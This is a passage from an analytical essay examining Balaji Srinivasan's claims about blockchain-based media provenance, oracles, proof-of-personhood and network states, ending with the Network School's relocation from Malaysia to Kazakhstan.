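The alternative is for the camera to sign what it records. Suppose a witness films a bridge collapsing. The phone runs the video file through a hash function, which produces a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. The blogger vinchenkov explains that, in the signing standards, this is a "hard binding" between the file and the statements attached to it, such as which device recorded it, when, and how it was edited. A chip in the phone then signs the hash and the statements with a private key that never leaves the chip.

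Next, a service timestamps the hash using Bitcoin's blockchain. To avoid a separate transaction for each file, it pairs up the hashes it has received, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains, called the Merkle root. Only the root goes on the blockchain. With a million files, the witness needs to keep 20 other hashes to show that the video was among them, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

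| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | The file is identical to the one the phone hashed | Whether that file was accurate |
| Signing | Someone with access to the phone's key approved it | Whether a thief had the key |
| Recording on Bitcoin | The file existed by about the time of that block | How much older it is |

None of these steps shows that the bridge collapsed. The witness might have filmed a model or pointed the phone at a screen. The caption may also name the wrong bridge, and a signature on the caption shows only who wrote it.

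A payment in bitcoin is different because recording it on the blockchain is what makes it happen. If the blockchain shows that a coin moved from one address to another, then it moved, because having a bitcoin just means being able to spend it under the ledger's rules. A bank transfer works the same way, except that the bank keeps the ledger and can correct it. A blockchain is very good evidence of its own transactions, but it cannot show whether the owner made a payment willingly or under threat.

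In defending the Stalin photograph, Srinivasan tries to infer from a file's date that it is genuine. "Who'd fake something so specific years in advance?" he asks. AI weakens this argument, which would have been strong in the 1930s. A forger can now produce a million variants of photographs that might later be disputed, record them all under one Merkle root for the price of one transaction, and reveal only the one that proves useful. The date is good evidence only if the forger could not have guessed what would later be worth faking, or if everyone can see what else the same person recorded.

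### The oracle problem

A blockchain can protect a statement about the outside world from tampering, but it cannot check that the statement is true. Computer scientists call this the oracle problem, after the services, known as oracles, that supply such statements. *SoK* (2021), a survey of oracles, notes that blockchains need one even for a random number, because every computer on the network must get the same result from the same inputs.

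Srinivasan has advised the oracle company Chainlink Labs. In a 2021 talk described in Chainlink Today's *Our information supply chain is broken*, he argued that a method that keeps price reports accurate would probably work for much else, because people have so much to gain from manipulating prices. The usual method takes the median of reports from many independent sources. If 21 sources report, an attacker has to corrupt 11 of them. His book extends this to everything, with a feed of events written by "billions of writers and sensors around the world", as quoted in Persuasion's review.

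Prices are an unusually easy case, however, because many people observe them at once and anyone can compare exchanges. Even so, in October 2022 a trader pushed up the price of a thinly traded token and used it as collateral to take about $110 million from the platform Mango Markets. The oracles had correctly reported the inflated price. Most disputed events have far fewer observers than market prices do, and using many sensors provides no more evidence than using one if they all copy the same feed.

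His proposal for counting the citizens of a network state is more convincing. Chainlink Today's *Balaji Srinivasan Explains How Oracles Could Create A Network State* (2022) describes independent audits of random samples. Suppose a community claims 1.7 million members, and an auditor picks 1,000 at random and finds that 950 are real people. The share of real members is then very likely between 93 and 97 percent, or about 1.6 million people. This works because the auditor checks members outside the blockchain, so the public has to trust the auditor instead of the community's founder.

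Elias objects in *What Blockchain Oracles Do Not See* that people mostly disagree about what facts mean. His example is the DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain from which an attacker drained about a third of the money in 2016. Ethereum's developers altered the ledger to return it, but a minority rejected the change and kept the old version running as a separate currency. Every transaction was public, yet people still argue over whether the change was a rescue or a betrayal. Srinivasan can mostly accept this objection, since he wants to separate facts from narratives and leave "advocates" to argue about the narratives. The episode is more of a problem for his claim that later rulers cannot rewrite a blockchain. The people who run a blockchain can change its history if enough of them agree, although in this case the holdouts kept the original for anyone to see.

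Elias also predicts that the powerful will corrupt oracles as soon as oracles matter, and that the public won't be able to tell. Srinivasan's answer to this, and to staged scenes, is a "web3 of trust", a network of people who vouch for each other with signatures. He conceded to Roy that someone can always put something in front of the camera, and that "at some point" a viewer must rely on "some human assertion". His full chain of custody therefore includes the person who sends the file. This is sensible and close to what a good newspaper already does with its sources. Cryptography makes it harder to impersonate a trusted person, but it doesn't help viewers decide whether to trust someone they don't know.

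### Witnesses without the right phone

Some advocates go further than Srinivasan. One who writes as Nic proposes "assuming that everything not committed to is fake", which would mean treating most of the world's genuine footage as fake. In May 2020 a teenager, Darnella Frazier, filmed the murder of George Floyd on an ordinary phone, and the video had no cryptographic signature. Investigators could rely on it because it matched footage from police body cameras and a shop's security camera, as well as the accounts of other witnesses. Under Nic's rule the police could have dismissed it. Srinivasan told Roy that billions of phones have no signing chip and that people will revolt against too much tracking, so he seems to regard signatures as extra evidence rather than a requirement for believing a video.

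Tracking is especially dangerous for witnesses. Roy's design ties each recording to a device, a time and a place, then publishes the signature on a permanent ledger. A government could use that record to find out who filmed its soldiers. Srinivasan warns in his book that a state could turn a total digital record into inescapable surveillance. One possible remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Roy gives the example of a customer who proves to a bartender that they are over 21 without showing a birthday or an address. A phone could similarly prove that an approved camera signed a video without showing which one. But a web of trust attaches reputations to names, so a witness who stays anonymous for safety has no reputation to draw on and may not be believed, even if their footage is important.

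### Cameras, platforms and viewers

The most widely used signing system, C2PA, does not need a blockchain. DeCenter's *Privacy Preserving Reality Protection* (2024) describes it as a technical standard for certifying where media came from, and an industry coalition of the same name maintains it. Its signed records, called Content Credentials, travel with the file, and software checks them against a list of approved certificate issuers. Roy's system uses C2PA to track edits and adds a ledger at the end.

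Camera makers have increasingly adopted credentials. Leica sold the first camera with built-in credentials in 2023, and in 2025 Google's Pixel 10 began attaching them by default to every photo from its camera app. Google signs each picture with a different key so that nobody can link two photos to the same phone, and the phone can add a trusted timestamp while offline. These features solve part of the problem of protecting privacy and of proving when a photo was taken, without a blockchain. However, Google's phones are a small share of those in use.

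In September 2025, weeks after Nikon added credentials to its Z6III camera, a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Writing those signatures to a blockchain would have preserved the false ones permanently.

Credentials often fail to reach the viewer even when the camera works. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video carrying Content Credentials to eight major platforms. Only YouTube told users that it was not real, in a description they had to open. A larger test that month by the publication Indicator found correct labels on about 30 percent of 516 AI-generated posts across several platforms. Both tests used fakes, but a platform that strips the credentials from a fake also strips them from a genuine photograph. A platform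 that compresses a video also changes its hash. The platforms may yet change, as Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, wrote at the start of 2026 that it would become "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media".

The evidence on how viewers respond to provenance information and warnings is mixed. The most direct test is a 2023 experiment by Kevin Feng and colleagues, who showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a social media feed with and without provenance information. The information made people trust deceptive media less, but it also made them doubt honest media when the credentials were incomplete or invalid, as they will be for many genuine files for years. In a 2025 study of 7,579 Americans by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, warning labels lowered belief in the posts' claims. In three experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people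 a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime. Many still relied on the confession after a specific warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning.

Most of this research concerns warnings about fakes, whereas Roy wants a pink check mark on genuine pictures. That mark could also mislead viewers if they take proof that a camera recorded a file as proof that the pictured event happened.

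### Proving that someone is human

A signature also cannot show whether a person or a program used the key. The Informer Post's *Balaji Srinivasan Says Crypto Will Become Money* quotes Srinivasan's suggestion that "you need scarce crypto assets to prove you're a human". Owning such assets would prove only that someone has money, and he had admitted in 2023 that a visitor "could still be a robot logging in with Ethereum".

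Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each human one credential. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded the largest, World. It photographs a person's irises with a device called the Orb, checks that the same eyes have not enrolled before, and stores a credential on the person's phone. The holder can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they are a unique human without revealing who they are. World had verified about 12 million people by mid-2025, less than 0.2 percent of humanity. Brazil barred the company from paying people for scans in January 2025, and that May a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya.

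These credentials help against bot farms by limiting how many accounts one person can open, but they do not stop people from selling or lending them. Nic's interviewer raised this objection, asking what would happen if people rented out their keys on a large scale. An AI agent with a rented credential would pass as human until someone noticed its behavior.

### What a blockchain adds to a signature

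The clearest benefit of a blockchain is protection against backdating. Suppose a thief steals a camera's key in 2030 and uses it to sign a fake dated 2026. The signature would be valid, but if the camera's owner had recorded the hash of every genuine picture on a blockchain when it was taken, the fake would be exposed by its lack of a 2026 entry. C2PA handles this with timestamps from approved companies, which is enough for most purposes. A blockchain is better when someone with a motive to lie might control the company, or when the company might no longer exist by the time a dispute arises.

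Guatemala's electoral tribunal had the tally sheets from the 2023 presidential election timestamped on Bitcoin, and prosecutors later seized electoral records and tried to annul the result. The timestamps meant that nobody could replace the digital copies without detection, but they could not show whether the sheets themselves contained irregularities, as the prosecutors alleged.

A public ledger also shows everyone the same history, so an archive cannot give one version to a court and another to the press. But the ledger does not keep the file. If Stalin's censors had destroyed every copy of the photograph, the hash would have survived, but nobody could have reconstructed the picture from it.

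The method is older than Bitcoin. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked out how to chain timestamps together in 1991, in work that Bitcoin's founding paper cites. Since 1995 their company, Surety, has published a weekly hash of its records in the classified notices of *The New York Times*, which Srinivasan wants the blockchain to replace as a source of truth. A forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world to change an old entry without being caught. Bitcoin offers the same protection about every ten minutes to anyone who can pay the fee.

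## Whether network communities can gain independence from states

A blockchain can record who belongs to a community, but the members still have to live somewhere, and governments control nearly all the habitable land. In 2025 the *Financial Times* put the number of startup societies at about 120, none of which has won recognition as a country.

### The case for exit

Supporters start from the idea that governments should compete for residents as companies do for customers. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, calls Srinivasan the most outspoken champion of startup societies and says he spreads "the gospel of competitive governance". In a favorable 2022 article on the book, the libertarian magazine Reason wrote that digital tools increasingly let people create "opt-in, fully voluntary communities".

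Suppose a resident values life under the present government at a and life under the best alternative at b, and moving costs m. The resident leaves when

b − a > m.

A government can therefore treat people up to m worse than a rival would before they leave. Anything that makes moving easier reduces m, including remote work and money that can cross borders without a bank's permission.

AIER's examples of successful new jurisdictions include Shenzhen and Dubai. Both grew rich, which is good evidence that new rules can transform a small area. But the Chinese and Emirati governments created those zones and kept control of them, so the examples are more relevant to states experimenting on their own land than to communities leaving states.

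Supporters also argue that people can try unusual rules if everyone affected has agreed to them. According to Persuasion's review, Srinivasan's network states could be democratic, corporate, theocratic or even dictatorial, as long as members could leave and take their cryptocurrency with them. The review traces the idea of government by contract to Paul-Émile de Puydt, a nineteenth-century economist and botanist.

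Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, accepts much of this. In *What do I think about network states?*, Buterin (2022) said he would happily live in "Keto Kosher", Srinivasan's imagined sugar-free society, because eating well is easier where every shop follows the same rule. Such a community needs some buildings but no political autonomy. Srinivasan's "FDA-free" society, which would offer treatments that American regulators have not approved, needs a government's consent. Srinivasan suggests Malta or a US governor willing to ignore federal drug law.

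Buterin is more excited by experiments of the second sort. For example, a zone could require liability insurance instead of licenses, or tax pollution instead of regulating each source of it. He thinks small trials would reward ideas that work, while ordinary politics rewards people who argue well. Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, already does some of this. Buterin notes in a later essay, *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, that biotech startups there sell treatments not yet available in the United States.

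He worries about experiments that harm outsiders, because a hundred lightly regulated laboratories would make dangerous research harder to stop. Better air filters and faster vaccines might protect everyone else from an engineered virus, but he sees "no self-defense against a super-intelligent unfriendly AI". He therefore wants network states to have limited sovereignty, which would also limit their independence from the governments Srinivasan distrusts.

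### Who can afford to leave

Buterin's other main worry is that network states will serve only the rich. He counted 42 countries that offered visas to digital nomads, and noted that wealthy Chinese could buy a second passport for a few hundred thousand dollars. The Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, mostly have no way into a rich country. He thinks exit could be a humane answer to persecution, since a group that left together would keep its community, but that it fails because "nobody is there to take them". The cost of moving, m, is highest for many of the people with the most reason to go. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *We need network societies, not network states*, Divya Siddarth, Glen Weyl and Anne-Marie Slaughter also object that people are not equally able to exit.

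In Srinivasan's favor, Buterin notes that the movement is unusually international, with a large Indian following and projects such as the Africa-focused Afropolitan. Differences between countries account for about two-thirds of global inequality, so a community could do real good by admitting talented people from poor countries, or by settling in a poor country and bringing in money. Neither would help most of the people trying to leave poor countries, and Buterin sees no option for them except changing immigration law through ordinary politics.

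### Founders and members

Srinivasan insists that a network community needs a founder. Buterin accepts that a founder is useful at the start, as Mark Zuckerberg was at Facebook, but says that "extremely large things being centralized is terrifying". As a community grows, its founder becomes more powerful and members find it harder to leave.

Buterin would have the constitution transfer more power to members as the community grows. He would allocate votes by person rather than by coins held, and perhaps reserve 20 percent of the votes for randomly chosen residents of the host city or country. Próspera's charter has a cruder provision for transferring power, which lets a majority rewrite the charter once the zone has 100,000 residents.

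Srinivasan replied that his concept could accommodate these changes and was "very much a toolbox rather than a manifesto", Levin reports in *Buterin Likes the Idea of 'Network States' Built Around the Blockchain*. His answer leaves founders to decide whether to adopt them. The book's definition does not mention letting members vote the founder out.

Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter place Srinivasan close to the "neoreactionary" movement, some of whose writers want an American monarchy, and warn that founders could seize members' assets. Private keys would not protect money that members had locked in a community contract or spent on community buildings. Gabriel Gatehouse, who profiled the movement for the BBC in 2024, called the network state Nietzschean, after the philosopher who admired exceptional people who make their own values. Schneider, who had compared the founder to a monarch, likes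 the idea of communities that cross borders, but wants them to be more democratic than Srinivasan's and to treat land as a common inheritance.

Srinivasan relies mainly on the right to leave to protect members from a bad founder. Citizens of a democracy can also leave, and they can vote, so a startup society protects its members better only if leaving it is much easier than leaving a country.

### Land, police and taxes

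In Econlib's *Balaji-land*, the economist Arnold Kling asks what would happen if he joined a network state while living in Silver Spring, Maryland. His county, his state and the US Treasury would still expect taxes, and his neighbors would still expect him to help pay for the playground. Moving abroad would not free him from federal tax, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Srinivasan's own exit depended on another state. He became a citizen of Singapore and gave up his American citizenship in 2023.

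Network communities would find it even harder to defend themselves. Buterin quotes an argument that the economist Noah Smith made after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Smith wrote that people can leave San Francisco for Austin, but if the United States collapses, those who move to Singapore or Estonia will soon answer to China or Russia. Buterin considers and rejects the reply that an army whose soldiers could all leave would never have invaded, because authoritarian states would suppress the impulse to leave while free societies embraced it.

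Smith, a friend of Srinivasan's who spoke at his conference in 2025, called Srinivasan's book "fairly idealistic and speculative" in *Network State, or a Network of States?* (2025). He proposed something modeled on the Hanseatic League, a medieval alliance of trading towns. Hillis, in *Functional local & network sovereignties*, objects that Srinivasan and Buterin both still base sovereignty on territory and on recognition by existing states. The political scientist Dave Karpf is more critical, and thinks Srinivasan skipped the practical questions altogether. In *The Tech Barons have a blueprint drawn in crayon*, he described the plan as "Galt's Gulch, plus blockchain", after the hidden valley to which Ayn Rand's industrialists retreat.

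The criticism that Srinivasan ignores states is partly unfair, because the last step of his plan is to negotiate with one. But Próspera's experience suggests that the negotiation never ends. Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and its supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera has responded by claiming more than $10 billion under a trade treaty. Venis (2026), in *No Country for Tech Bros*, adds that the Trump administration supported a right-wing candidate in the next Honduran election, "seemingly to protect the future of the zone", though this motive is Venis's inference. Próspera's best defenses against the Honduran government have been a treaty between governments and, possibly, the support of a stronger government.

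### The people who stay

Critics also worry about the institutions people would leave behind. Buterin warns that if everyone's first response to a national problem is to move to an enclave, nobody will be left to maintain the country, including the infrastructure the enclaves depend on. In *The New York Times*, the writer Anand Giridharadas called the idea millenarian, meaning a belief that the present order will end and a better one will replace it. In *No Exit Opportunities*, Farrell places it in a long Silicon Valley tradition of trying to escape politics. One of his examples is Ross Ulbricht, who founded the online drug market Silk Road and trusted competition to keep such organizations from becoming tyrannies. US authorities arrested him in 2013 and seized the site's bitcoin.

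Srinivasan defends his position by arguing that American institutions are failing anyway, so liberal values need somewhere else to survive. This argument relies on his forecast of collapse, which events have not supported so far. Buterin's version does not need the forecast, because he sees network states as a backup and a source of policies for countries to copy. Startup societies are still so small that they can hardly be draining the countries their members leave.

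Srinivasan's proposal for San Francisco is disturbing evidence of his attitude to people who stay. In 2024 the journalist Gil Duran reported in *The New Republic* on a podcast in which Srinivasan had proposed that technology workers, whom he called Grays, take control of parts of the city. Grays would wear gray T-shirts, carry cards admitting them to their own districts, and keep out the liberal Blues. They would win over the police partly by giving jobs to officers' relatives. Srinivasan called this "something like tech Zionism" and justified it by saying that Blues had driven people like him out of the city first.

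Duran described the plan as a purge, and it is hard to reconcile with the book, in which a community has authority over people because they chose to join it. The Blues already living in those districts would not have chosen to join, and the Grays would be taking over a city rather than leaving one.

### A hotel in Forest City

Srinivasan opened his own community, the Network School, in September 2024. It occupied a hotel in Forest City, a development on reclaimed land in the Malaysian state of Johor, about an hour from Singapore. Venis writes that Chinese and Malaysian firms had planned to spend $100 billion there over twenty years and house 700,000 people, but the project stalled after they spent close to $5 billion.

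The school combined a startup incubator with a residential community and a self-improvement retreat. CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the first cohort had 128 people and that several hundred later lived there at a time. Guests had workspaces, a gym, classes and meals, and paid from about $1,500 a month, which is more than most people in the world earn but less than rent alone in many American cities.

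In his announcement, Srinivasan invited "dark talent" and "frontiersmen", and described the goal as "bootstrapping a startup society capable of bootstrapping other startup societies". He decided who was admitted. Venis, a reporter who has written about the movement for years, asked a member leading a group of young builders there for help getting access, but the member said it was out of his control. The community refused to admit Venis, even though it hoped to win recognition by publishing an auditable census.

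In July 2026, people online alleged that Israelis were involved in the Network School and had used second passports to enter Malaysia, which has no diplomatic relations with Israel. The Johor authorities opened an inquiry. *Malaysia's Network School probe raises questions over openness to tech talent* (Daniele, 2026) reported on July 17 that Srinivasan had paused further investment in the country and might withdraw his money, depending on talks with officials.

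Daniele describes the law as a general ban on Israeli passport holders who lack special approval, whereas CTech describes it as a permit requirement for Israeli citizens. The difference matters for dual nationals, because one traveling on an American passport might think the first rule did not apply but could hardly think so about the second.

The authorities then ordered the campus to close over a licensing violation. According to CTech, the order followed an immigration investigation into the reports about Israelis, so the controversy very likely brought the school to officials' attention. But the violation and the timing of the order do not prove that anyone entered the country illegally or that licensing was a pretext. Srinivasan appealed to the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, but the school left Malaysia.

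### What the threat to leave was worth

Within days, Srinivasan signed a five-year memorandum of understanding with a new host, Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. It provides for a new campus and an annual Network State conference. Such memorandums usually record intentions and contain little that either side could enforce in court.

The Kazakh branch opened at Alem.ai, the international AI center in the capital, Astana. Astana TV's *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026), a September 4 report on the official launch, lists the guests as Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister and AI minister, and representatives of the state-backed technology cluster Astana Hub and the Astana International Financial Centre. The school offers much the same mix as before, plus a separate program for families with children. The broadcaster says the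 school could eventually become a testing ground for communities that combine a digital economy with physical infrastructure.

By October, Srinivasan's plans included communities with housing, training and jobs. Fernandez (2026) discussed how Farcaster, a social network that runs partly on a blockchain, fits into those plans in *Qué pinta Farcaster en el proyecto de Balaji en Kazajistán*. On November 4, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev received Srinivasan and welcomed Network School's Kazakhstan branch. Srinivasan's stated priorities, as reported by Kemelova (2026) in *Tokayev Meets Network School Founder, Welcomes Launch of Kazakhstan Branch*, included digital services, developing people's skills and a good environment for innovation, but not independence.

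The closure is strong evidence that Malaysia could end this community, though critics take it as proof that any host can end one whenever it likes. The school owned no territory, its residents needed Malaysian permission to stay, and Srinivasan's warning that he might take his money elsewhere did not save it. The school's small economic contribution helps explain why. If 500 guests each paid $1,500 a month, it would take in $9 million a year, about 0.002 percent of Malaysia's national income. Its investments and its residents' other spending would add to that, but no plausible total would outweigh a dispute about Israel in Malaysian politics.

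Supporters can fairly answer that the school survived and that the book never promised independence without the consent of existing states. Competition between governments also worked roughly as the theory predicts, since Kazakhstan wanted what Malaysia had rejected. But that competition helped the founder, who could negotiate with ministers. Residents who had settled near Singapore had to either leave the community or follow it more than 6,000 kilometers to one of the world's coldest capitals.

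The school could move quickly because it had so few local ties. If it had bought a town, as later steps of Srinivasan's plan require, it would have had more to offer a host but also far more to lose. A network state is supposed to reduce this danger by spreading its property across many countries, so that no single government can close all of it. The school lacked this protection because its several hundred people were all in one hotel.

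Harinder Singh, a Malaysian digital nomad whom Daniele interviewed, doubted that the affair would put off other remote workers. He said they decide based on "visa clarity, cost of living, internet reliability and community". A startup society can provide community and perhaps lower the cost of living, but it needs a government to grant visas and, usually, permission to run internet cables.

### What crypto contributed

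Crypto mattered most before the school opened. It gave Srinivasan part of his fortune and much of his audience, and Buterin and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong were among the advertised speakers at his 2025 conference. Guests at the hotel were paying for room and board, which does not require a blockchain. When the authorities closed the campus, residents who held their own keys could leave with their savings intact, but so could anyone with an ordinary foreign bank account. Private keys could not protect the building from the closure order. The school then depended on a ministry to sign a document providing its next host.

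In theory, Buterin explains, blockchains and network states are connected because both are meant to be "a new root", with the final say over their own disputes, whereas a dispute inside a company eventually goes to a national court. He concedes that full sovereignty may be available to only about five countries, those with nuclear weapons or largely self-sufficient economies, and that enclaves are even more exposed to national regulation than individual blockchain users. The Network School was under the final authority of Malaysia's government and is now under that of Kazakhstan's.

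That government is building up AI itself. It has an AI ministry and expects the school to attract engineers, companies and investment. Srinivasan could reasonably say that this spreads AI beyond the United States and China, as his picture of many rival AIs requires. Kazakhstan is also one of the countries he hopes will stay independent of both, though it borders China, and the two were building a "digital bridge" for their data economies the week he met Tokayev. But the arrangement gives residents no added check on the AI of the state they live in, and their community depends on the goodwill of the ministry that oversees it.

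Kazakhstan has shown how a government can limit local access to a global blockchain. In January 2022, its government responded to mass protests by shutting down the internet across most of the country, then the world's second-largest center of Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin kept running on computers elsewhere, but most people in Kazakhstan could not get online to use it.
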